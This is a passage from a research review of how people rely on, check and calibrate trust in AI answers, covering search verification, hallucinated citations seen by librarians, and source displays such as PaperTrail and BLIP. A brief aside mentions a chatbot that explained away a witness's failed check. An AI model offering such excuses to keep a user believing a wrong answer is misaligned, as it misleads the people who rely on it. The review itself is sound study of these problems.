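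A preference of 57 is mild, so it is less surprising that it had little effect. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they preferred, whether human or AI. Their stated intention to take an adviser's advice also predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. Asking people what they will do with an adviser's advice may therefore be more informative than asking which adviser they like.

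Other research has found a similar gap between choosing an adviser and following one. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), three experiments with 1,176 people compared investment recommendations from ChatGPT with those from a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* likewise found that people rated an adviser as less competent when they knew it was AI, but did not rate its advice as worse.

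Trust in AI may mainly affect whether people ask for its advice. Shaw and Nave let participants decide whether to consult the chatbot, and those who trusted AI more deferred to it more. Musso and Kappes assigned the adviser, so even the most distrustful participants saw its advice, and distrust made no difference to how much they followed it. If this explains the different results, distrust protects people better from a chatbot they have to open than from an AI summary that appears above their search results. No experiment has directly compared advice that people choose to consult with advice they are shown, and the two studies also used very different tasks.

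Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's investment advice was any good, so the equal influence of AI and human advice does not show that participants judged well. They may have been right to take the AI's advice and wrong to prefer a human, or the reverse.

But a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to act on it. For example, they were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human rather than an AI had recommended it, but rated the AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to follow it. People were more receptive to AI when the stakes were low. The investment experiments required people to act, but with small sums, so their results may not extend to decisions about health.

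People can also give artificial advisers too little weight. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some worse, and they differed in confidence and in how well it matched their accuracy. Advice improved participants' performance, but less than it could have, partly because they consistently overvalued their own judgment. They also paid too little attention to differences between advisers.

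This seems to conflict with the film experiments, in which people accepted almost anything. One difference is that people can overvalue their own judgment only if they have formed one before asking. People who have already settled on an answer typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's, according to earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. The lighthouse reader might therefore resist a wrong name better if she wrote down what she remembered before opening the chatbot, but she would also find it harder to accept a right one.

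## What do people do when a check contradicts the AI or finds nothing?

People who compare a chatbot's answer with web search results often say they go with the search results when the two disagree. Their actual behavior is harder to establish because researchers who record whether people searched often don't record what people found.

Yazan and colleagues collected some of the most detailed evidence in an experiment with 199 people, six questions and a chatbot that was right half the time. The chatbot's answer appeared on the same page as each question, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. A button opened Google's results for the question, and people could also use any other website or AI tool. They earned £0.10 for each right answer.

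### Who checks

Using websites other than AI tools, 82 people checked every question, 63 checked none, and only 54 checked some. People were no more likely to visit such a site when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and which question they were answering made no difference. For most participants, checking seems to have been more a habit than a response to a suspicious answer.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites and somewhat less likely to consult other AI tools. They were more likely to send the same chatbot another message, which is usually a weak check.

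At the end, the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Only 33 said they always checked, fewer than half the number who had visited a non-AI site for every question. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 14 people said they always verified chatbot answers, 39 said they never did, and the remaining 94.7% said they sometimes did. These figures imply about 1,000 respondents, so only about 1.4% said they always checked, whereas 41% of participants in the experiment actually checked every time. But the experiment probably encouraged checking, because it paid for right answers, put a search button beside every question and openly recorded people's browsing.

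### Did checking help?

The table shows how several measures were related to the odds of answering correctly. A figure of 1.5 means the odds were 1.5 times as high. The last row compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one, and the other rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
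|---|---|---|
| Visits to non-AI sites | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Visits to other AI tools | 1.7* | 1.1 |
| Chatbot literacy | 0.9 | 1.5* |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4* | 0.6* |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2* | 2.5* |
| Warm chatbot | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The number of visits people made to non-AI sites did not predict their accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The number of visits is a crude measure, since a person may open six pages because the first five disagreed. But the results were the same when the researchers looked only at whether someone had visited any such page.

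Yazan and colleagues suggest using other AI tools to check answers, but the evidence for this advice is weak. People who used these tools more were more accurate overall. However, each person did no better on questions where they used the tools more than usual, so something else about these people may explain their accuracy. Using the tools also predicted accuracy only when the chatbot was right, so it may have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

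People rated how well they understood seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", as a measure of their chatbot literacy. Those with higher ratings gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong, and their answers were not clearly worse when it was right. The ratings did not predict whether people checked. The researchers suggest that chatbot literacy helps people judge what they find.

People who rated a question as hard for the chatbot did much better when the chatbot was wrong and much worse when it was right. They gave the rating after answering, so checking may have partly shaped it. Someone who found a website that contradicted the chatbot could easily have decided that the question had been too hard for it. If so, these people were acting on checks that contradicted the chatbot, including some that led them to reject a correct answer.

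All of these links are correlational, because people chose how much to check and already differed in trust and literacy. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style, which was either neutral or warm, with emojis and openings like "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people had about twice the odds of agreeing with the warm version as with the neutral one. The estimated effect was similar when the chatbot was right, but it could have been due to chance. Warmth may therefore have made people more willing to accept any answer. It had no detectable effect on whether they checked and did not significantly lower their accuracy.

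### Anchoring or misleading websites?

Yazan and colleagues think visiting websites did not help because the chatbot's answer anchored the search. People saw that answer first, looked for agreement between sources, and accepted one website that agreed as enough. This could happen even to people who distrusted the chatbot.

Misleading websites are another possible explanation. For the chatbot's wrong answers, the researchers used the most common misleading answers in search results. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so a participant who opened it would have seen the chatbot's answer supported if it was wrong and contradicted if it was right. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, argues that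 people struggle to identify which evidence separates true claims from false ones, even when they can find it.

To see why it matters what people found, suppose a chatbot gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a web search seems to confirm 45 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Search confirms | Search does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 |

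A user who accepts only the confirmed answers will accept 30 wrong ones, even though she never ignores a failed check. She will still judge 65 answers correctly, compared with 50 if she accepted everything, so even a search this misleading should help somewhat.

If visiting websites really made no difference in the experiment, there are at least three possible explanations. The search results may have been worse than in this example, people may have disregarded failed checks, or the people who searched more may have known less to begin with. The log didn't record what the pages contained, so we can't use it to tell which of these explanations apply.

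The sample may also have been unusual. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install a browser extension. To remove careless participants, the researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under 300 seconds, but some of those people may have been the most trusting users.

Other evidence on whether checking helps is mixed. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed 22 people as each did four tasks using web search, a chatbot or both. Using at least one verification tactic was almost uncorrelated with answering correctly (0.03), though 88 sessions are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on medical questions, in which searching the web reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy. People with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without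 it.

### Searches that strengthen false beliefs

Searching online can make a false claim more convincing. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) describe five experiments they ran between late 2019 and late 2021. They selected popular recent news articles from mainstream and low-quality sources, and professional fact-checkers rated each one. Participants judged whether the articles were true, either with or without searching online.

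In the first and fifth studies, the researchers randomly assigned some people to search and compared them with people they had not asked to search. In the other three, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of judgments that an article was true.

| Study | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1: within two days of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
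| 2: before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3: same articles as study 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4: articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5: Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had judged a false article to be false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their answer to false. Some people may have changed their minds because the researchers asked them twice, but this can't explain the results of the first and fifth studies.

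Belief in true articles also tended to rise, so searching seems mainly to have made people more willing to call an article true. Whether this helps them depends on what share of the articles they check are true. At the rates in the first study, searching would improve their judgments overall if more than about 44% were true, and at the rates in the second, if more than about 77% were. If people search only when they are suspicious, false articles probably make up a larger share of what they check than of what they read, so searching may help them less.

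The fact-checkers often disagreed, so the verdicts on the articles were uncertain, and some participants who came to believe a "false" article may have had good reason to. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the articles for which no single fact-checker could have changed the majority verdict. The effects were in the same direction, but two of the four they tested on the true-or-false measure were no longer statistically significant.

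The researchers attribute the results to data voids, topics or phrases for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of participants' searches for that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable news site among the top results, compared with none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it. Reliable outlets rarely use the phrase. Low-quality sites often copy stories from one another, so several websites that agree may all rely on the same original story.

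In the fifth study, a browser extension recorded the first ten results of each search. Among searches that used the headline or web address of a false article, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. When the researchers removed the original article from the results, the shares fell to 57% and 18%. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search using the headline or web address.

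But only about 9% of searches used the exact headline or address. At these rates, about three-quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable site used other words. Some of those searches probably included a distinctive phrase from the article, as in the famine example, so avoiding the headline is not enough to avoid unreliable sites.

Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This is consistent with unreliable results causing the increase but doesn't prove it, because participants' search terms affected which results they saw. A person who already believed an article might have searched using its wording, and so found more unreliable sites.

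*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 cases from the fifth study in which people searched for information about a misleading article. In 46.3% of them, the person ended up believing the article. People who correctly rejected an article had made slightly more searches on average (1.82 against 1.53), and their searches used fewer words from its headline. Later searches tended to return more reliable sites. Persistence may help, or people who already doubt an article may search for longer.

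People sometimes find misinformation less credible after searching online. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched a misleading video and then searched online. Their average rating of its credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But the study compared ratings before and after the search, so some people might have become more doubtful without searching.

These studies were about news and videos, but chatbot users may have similar problems. If a model has learned a false claim from the web, a search may find the same claim on the pages it learned from. A search for an invented book title would once have found nothing, but this is becoming less certain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. According to Information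 Today, such citations also appear in Google Scholar. The lighthouse reader might therefore find the invented title in another writer's bibliography and mistake that for confirmation.

### Doubting, checking and relying

How a check affects a person's decision depends on several earlier steps. Blanchard and colleagues review research relevant to organization-backed AI advisors, which are chatbots that a company, hospital, employer or public body provides and that users reasonably treat as speaking for it. They separate reliance from skepticism, which means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and from verification, which means comparing the answer with another source.

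People can doubt an AI's answer, check it or rely on it without doing the other two. An airline passenger may doubt a chatbot's answer about refunds but not check it because the queue is moving. She may check it and misread the policy. Or she may find a page that contradicts the answer and follow the chatbot anyway.

The passenger in the last case may not be careless, because the chatbot and the policy page both come from the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer might reasonably treat a chatbot's answer as a commitment by the company. Lawyers have more responsibility to check. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations, treating the filings as failures of their professional duty to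 verify.

Direct evidence on organizations' own chatbots is rare, so most of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate tested other AI tools. By their count, all 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism, but none examined both verification and skepticism. Researchers therefore often infer from changes in people's decisions that they became more doubtful or checked more.

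That inference can fail because people's general trust in AI may not match how they treat its specific answers. In one experiment in the review, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Conversely, a person who trusts a chatbot may still check every answer out of habit and follow whatever she finds.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer itself, for example because it is implausible, and doubting a type of content, such as citations or medical advice. None of the studies varied the type of content within one experiment, so it is unclear whether a user would check an invented book title more readily than an invented refund rule.

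### Reports from libraries and archives

Librarians see people whose checks have failed, because users ask them for items that a chatbot made up. In beSpacific's extract from a 404 Media report, Alison Macrina of the Library Freedom Project describes patrons becoming defensive about a chatbot's recommendations. She says more people seem to trust their preferred model over a human librarian. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* reports that people insist the titles are real and accuse librarians of hiding them.

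The original statements are more cautious than Gizmodo's account. Gizmodo attributes the disbelief partly to Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia, whom Vergano interviewed for *Scientific American*. Vergano's article, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, doesn't report her saying that people disbelieve librarians. She estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, and says that some of these include invented citations. The 15% therefore doesn't measure how many questions contain invented citations or how many users refuse to accept that an item doesn't exist.

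The ICRC's notice on invented archive references, which Library Learning Space (2026) dates to December 2025, also addresses the idea that an archive is hiding material. It states that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". This suggests that the archive expected some users to suspect this, but the notice doesn't mention any actual accusations.

Such a suspicion can make a false claim very hard to correct. If a user believes that an archive hides certain documents, she should expect to find nothing whether or not the one she is looking for exists. An empty search then gives her no reason to doubt the chatbot. The chatbot that told a robbery witness why they might have missed a tattoo offered a similar explanation for a failed check.

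Some people who insist that a title exists may also be relying on experience from before chatbots. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, says in *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (Roth, 2026) that she could once be fairly certain that any citation someone sent her existed somewhere. That experience was a good reason to doubt a search that found nothing, but it doesn't apply to citations from a chatbot that invents one title in five.

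Marcyk says she can't prove that a reference doesn't exist, but she can tell the user where a real article would appear and that it isn't there. This is more informative than saying that a search failed, because it explains why the search would probably have found the article if it existed. Falls finds it much harder to show that a unique record doesn't exist than a published work, since a letter may be in only one archive while many libraries may list the same book.

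Eddie Kristan, another librarian, searches his own catalogue and then WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. He becomes suspicious only if both searches fail. Many of the requests he received were for titles from a newspaper's summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI. Readers may not have known that AI was involved, so they may have believed the titles were real because they trusted the newspaper.

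Other people accept the result of a failed check. Gizmodo quotes a user who went to a bookshop for a plausible old French book that ChatGPT had mentioned and found that it didn't exist. It also quotes a local history site whose users start with AI and then wonder why they can't find anything to support its answers. The site's users haven't dismissed the empty search or concluded that the AI was wrong.

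### Why these reports can't give a rate

To know how often people side with the AI after a failed check, researchers would need to count everyone whose check failed, but librarians meet only the people who ask for help. Suppose 600 people search a catalogue for a title that a chatbot invented and find nothing. Sixty of them contact a librarian, and 30 of those insist that the book exists. Those 30 are half of the people the librarian meets but only 5% of the people whose search failed. The true share could be higher than 5%, because some of the other 540 may still believe the book exists.

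Librarians' recollections add further uncertainty, since an angry patron is easier to remember than one who says "never mind". The Library Freedom Project surveyed 555 library workers in September and October 2025. *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026) lists "unquestioning belief in AI summaries" and hallucinated materials among the effects on patrons that the workers described. But the preliminary results give no percentages for these effects, and the survey did not include patrons.

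The survey was also likely to attract critics of AI. *LFP - AI in Libraries Survey* (Guild, 2025) relays the invitation, which says the survey reflects the organisation's "skeptical approach" and focuses mostly on potential harms. The responses are useful descriptions of what some librarians have seen, but they can't show how common it is.

Continuing requests for nonexistent articles are not evidence of insistence either, because someone who asks a librarian to find an article may believe it exists or may be trying to find out. The March 2026 Information Today column says that its author expected these requests to fall as the problem became better known, but they have kept coming. Zhao and colleagues' count of hallucinated citations does cover a defined set of papers, but the people who wrote those papers may never have checked the references.

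### What happens when researchers control the result of the check?

No published experiment appears to have given people an AI's answer and then randomly assigned what their check would find. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned whether the chatbot was right, but they let people choose whether to check and did not record what those people found. So someone who accepted a wrong answer after visiting three websites may have ignored three contradictions or found three confirmations. Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned whether people searched, but the search results depended on what people typed, and the study did not involve an AI's answer.

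Elsweiler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which search results slanted towards a wrong answer made people less likely to answer correctly, and results slanted towards the right answer made them more likely to. This shows that search results can change what people believe, but the experiments don't show whether a contradiction has less effect on people who already have a confident answer from a chatbot.

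A direct test could show everyone the same chatbot answer and randomly assign one of four search results: a page that confirms it, a page that contradicts it, no results, or a partial match. The test would also have to vary separately whether the chatbot was right. Otherwise, people would find contradictions mainly when the chatbot was wrong, and rejecting its answer would nearly always look wise. Measuring people's confidence before and after the search would show how much each result changed it, and a "don't know" option would show whether they suspended judgment.

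Participants would also need some experience of how often the search misses real items. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether participants gave an empty result too much or too little weight.

Yazan and colleagues suggest a laboratory study with a fixed set of sources, which would allow such control. They note that it would be less realistic, because people at home can rephrase a search, try another website or stop when they find something that agrees with the chatbot.

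## Do citations and source displays make reliance better calibrated?

Many AI tools now show sources next to their answers, so a user can check an answer without starting her own search. She may use the sources this way, or she may take their presence as a sign that the answer is right and check nothing.

Experiments show that citations and source displays change how much people trust an AI. It is much less clear whether they make reliance better calibrated, because most of the experiments did not record whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

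### What the user has to do

The simplest display is a list of links or numbered citations. Suppose the lighthouse reader asks when a lighthouse was built, and the chatbot answers "1862" and gives three links. To check the answer, she has to open a page, find the sentence about the date and decide whether it supports the answer. If the first page doesn't mention a date, she has to try the others.

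Some tools show the matching passage from the source when a reader clicks on a sentence in the answer. The reader no longer has to look for the passage, but still has to judge whether it supports the answer, and may not see that the next paragraph of the source corrects the passage.

Other tools split the answer into claims and try to match each one to a claim in the sources. The software then also checks whether the sources support the answer, and the reader only has to decide whether to trust its matches.

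| Display | What the user sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Web addresses | Open the page, find the passage and judge it |
| Passages | Text from the source | Judge the passage and look for missing context |
| Matched claims | Which claims have a match in the sources | Check the matches, and check that unmatched claims really lack support |

Software can make more mistakes when it does more of the work for a user. With all three displays, she also checks the answer against sources the tool chose, so her check is less independent than a search of her own.

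### Citations that few people check

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, displayed as small numbers. Some people got valid citations, meaning top Google results for the text of the answer, while others got random web addresses from earlier participants' questions. The two kinds looked alike until someone held the mouse over a number to reveal the address.

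Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could have been due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13-point rise they found could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

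It is also hard to explain why random citations earned less trust than valid ones. Participants could discover that a citation was random only by holding the mouse over it, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. To lower the average across all answers by 0.27 points, each discovery would have had to lower a rating by nearly three points. But answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55, and people did not rate later answers lower after checking a random citation. The difference may therefore be partly due to chance, since only 87 people saw random citations and 110 saw valid ones.

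Even the checks people made were weak, because a web address can show that a citation is about the wrong subject but not whether the page supports the answer. Some checks may also have been accidental, since it is easier to pass the mouse over five citation numbers than over one. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

### Did checking lower trust?

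People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers' theory is that doubt leads people to check, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But the paper's abstract describes the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked citations, which could suggest that checking caused the decrease.

Either explanation would produce the same correlation. So could a vague or surprising answer, which might both lower trust and make people look at the source. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because people chose whether to check. To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to look at a citation before rating the answer.

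### Invalid links in AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested reference links on a much larger scale, with 4,927 American adults. Everyone saw answers from Google's AI search to the same nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The researchers randomly varied how they presented the answers, but not their text.

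Adding links had small effects, raising trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Each person who saw links got valid ones for some questions and invalid ones for others. Invalid links lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are hallucinated or broken, but their test of invalid links was mild. For seven of the questions, they replaced only one reference. For the other two, Google's original references already included hallucinated ones, so both versions were the same. Someone who opened a link could easily have picked a good one. The experiment shows that one bad reference did little damage to trust, but people might react differently if every link were bad.

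An answer with a bad reference can still be true, so participants who trusted an answer with a broken link may have been right to trust it. Because the answer text was always the same, the experiment can't show whether links made people more likely to accept errors.

The researchers also tested coloured highlighting, which gives users the result of a check instead of a source to check. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange highlighting than when they saw both colours.

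The orange highlighting therefore covered both contradictions and searches that found nothing, which can deserve very different weight. Participants also rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether they doubted the orange statements more than the green ones.

### When an unopened link is a good sign

It can be reasonable to trust an answer slightly more because it has a link. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and gives a link with 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a link should raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 80% to about 82%.

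She would learn much more by opening the linked page. Suppose linked pages support 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Her confidence should then rise to 0.95 if the page supports the answer and fall to 0.36 if it doesn't.

The small increases in trust in the two experiments could therefore have been sensible. To judge that, researchers would need to know how much more often answers with links are right than answers without them, and neither experiment measured this.

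### Matching claims to evidence

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a display that matches claims for people who ask a language model about scientific papers. It works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a model reads every paragraph of the papers and lists the claims it finds. Software then searches the papers for sentences similar to each claim and stores them as evidence.
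2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into claims, with any evidence given for them.
3. The software selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with equivalent claims in the answer.

The user can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim from a paper and its evidence. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer included, and red cards show those it left out. The red cards are an advantage over a list of links, because a user who opens a cited page to confirm one sentence is unlikely to notice what the answer omitted.

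The papers may support a claim in the answer even when the software finds no match, so the user needs to know how often the software misses supported claims. In the researchers' tests, the step that extracts claims recovered 88% of those that people had marked in biomedical abstracts. It recovered 62% in a second set of texts, where another model had produced the reference claims.

Suppose the papers support 90 of 100 claims in the chatbot's answers, and the software finds matches for 88% of the supported claims and 5% of the unsupported ones. A user who deleted every unmatched claim would delete about 20 claims, including about 11 that the papers support. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether the model made an error or the software missed the support.

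### The PaperTrail trial

The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words about research on Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler display for the other, which showed the original source text when they clicked on a highlighted sentence. The trial had no condition without a source display.

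| Measure | Highlighted passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. People said they trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they changed the draft about as much as they did with the simpler display. One participant did not believe everything the AI said but thought it was close enough for the task.

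Time pressure may explain some of this. The researchers advised people to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to respond to a new question, though answers to suggested questions were ready in advance. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants. Some had finished each task in under ten minutes without using the display's features, some had typed gibberish, and some reported that delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers chose whom to exclude without looking at the main results, which guards against one kind of bias. But the results describe only people who engaged with the display, and if others ignore it or give up on it because it is slow, that is also evidence about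 how well it works.

### Why counting edits doesn't measure overreliance

In the trial, researchers measured reliance by how little people changed the draft. They removed common words such as "the", reduced the rest to their basic forms, and counted how many words each person had added, deleted or replaced. They divided this count by the length of the longer version and subtracted the result from one, so a score of 1 means the person left the draft unchanged.

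Suppose a draft has 150 words after this preparation, and three of them are wrong figures. A careful editor who corrects the three figures and changes nothing else scores 0.98, which looks like almost total reliance. Another editor replaces 60 words to improve the style and scores only 0.60, despite leaving all three errors in place.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so the trial can't show whether people removed more errors with PaperTrail. People's lower trust did not lead them to rewrite more in the trial.

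With the highlighted passages, people who trusted the model more changed the draft less (a correlation of 0.57), while with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. This could be a sign of better calibration, since people using PaperTrail may have been responding to what they found in the display rather than to their general trust in the model. But the researchers calculated dozens of correlations from 26 people, so the difference could also be chance.

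### Putting the evidence beside the answer

People check more when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's level of certainty and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

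One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI rated this false, with 31% certainty. A document in one of the boxes explained that the claim distorted a quotation. The original said that a poorly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. About a third also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain. The rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

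Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Having the documents on the same page probably helped, but the task also encouraged people to look. In early test sessions, people had focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI's verdict, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the verdict, and added a five-minute limit.

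The table shows how often people used the AI's verdicts. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and bias (c), calculated from these averages with the earlier formulas.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the AI was or wasn't certain | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| Why it reached the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| None | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |

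The explanations barely changed how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. The group that saw explanations of the verdict used slightly more verdicts of both kinds, but this could have been chance. People in both explanation groups were less likely to open all the documents (55% and 57%) than people without explanations (83%). People may therefore have partly relied on the explanations in place of the documents, with little effect on their decisions.

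Overall, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they relied on the AI more when it was right. The documents may have made this possible, but everyone had access to them, so there is no comparison group without them. With only eight claims, the difference could also partly reflect which claims the researchers chose. Some of the wrong verdicts may have looked implausible even to people who hadn't read the documents, and participants said they used their own knowledge in about a fifth of their decisions.

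People used 63% of the AI's verdicts when its stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. This didn't help them, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that verdicts with high certainty were right no more often than the others.

Choosing to do more research also differs from rejecting a verdict, because it can mean suspending judgment. Participants received a fixed payment and did not have to do the research, so choosing it had no downside for them. They might have used more of the verdicts, both right and wrong, if choosing research had meant spending an hour in a library.

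The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge the sources, most often by whether the text contained statistics. Statistics are a poor test of reliability because an unreliable website can print them as easily as a reliable one.

### Showing why the model gave an answer

A display of passages can also mislead users by showing text that the answer doesn't depend on. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models to identify the sentences that supported their answers about long documents. Given only those sentences, the models repeated their original answers in 53% to 74% of cases on average, depending on the model.

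Their system, BLIP, instead finds a small set of sentences that leads the model to the same answer. It first discards blocks of text that seem irrelevant. It then removes more sentences, testing whether the answer changes, until removing any remaining sentence would change it.

Eight people tried BLIP on police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 on average for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages that another program chose for similarity to the question and answer. Without any passages, they typically searched the document for keywords about twice and skimmed around 18 matches.

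These ratings suggest that BLIP saves people work, but the study did not measure whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. A passage that reproduces an answer shows what led the model to it, but a model that misread the passage the first time will probably misread it again. A person may notice the problem, however. One passage from a police record listed someone as both "involved officer" and "reporting officer", so a user who saw it could recognise that it was unclear whether he had used force.

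BLIP's short passages can also leave out contradictions. Suppose a report names an officer on page 3 but retracts the name as a mistake on page 30. If the model misses the retraction and gives the officer's name, the shortest passage that reproduces its answer will come from page 3, and the user will see what looks like good support for a wrong answer.

### Did people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones?

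None of the five trials did all three things needed to tell whether source displays make reliance better calibrated: identify which answers were right, record which ones people accepted, and compare people who had a source display with people who didn't.

| Trial | Separated right answers from wrong ones? | What it recorded | Included a condition without sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | No | Trust ratings | Yes |
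| Li and Aral | No | Trust and willingness to share | Yes |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | No | Trust ratings and number of edits | No |
| Warren and colleagues | Yes | Use of the AI's verdicts | No |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Usefulness ratings | Yes |

Changes in trust can't fill this gap, because people can become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a new display makes the earlier user more suspicious. She had accepted 76 of 80 right answers and 16 of 20 wrong ones. If her d′ stays at 0.80 and she now accepts only 68 of the right answers, she will accept about 12 of the wrong ones.

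Her overreliance has fallen from 80% to about 60%, but she now judges only 76 answers correctly instead of 80. She rejects four more wrong answers but also eight more right ones, so the display helps her only if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. The fall in trust among PaperTrail's users could reflect this kind of change or a real improvement in judgment.

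The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, in which people answered questions with the help of a language model. As Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe it, showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones, while explanations tended to increase reliance on both.

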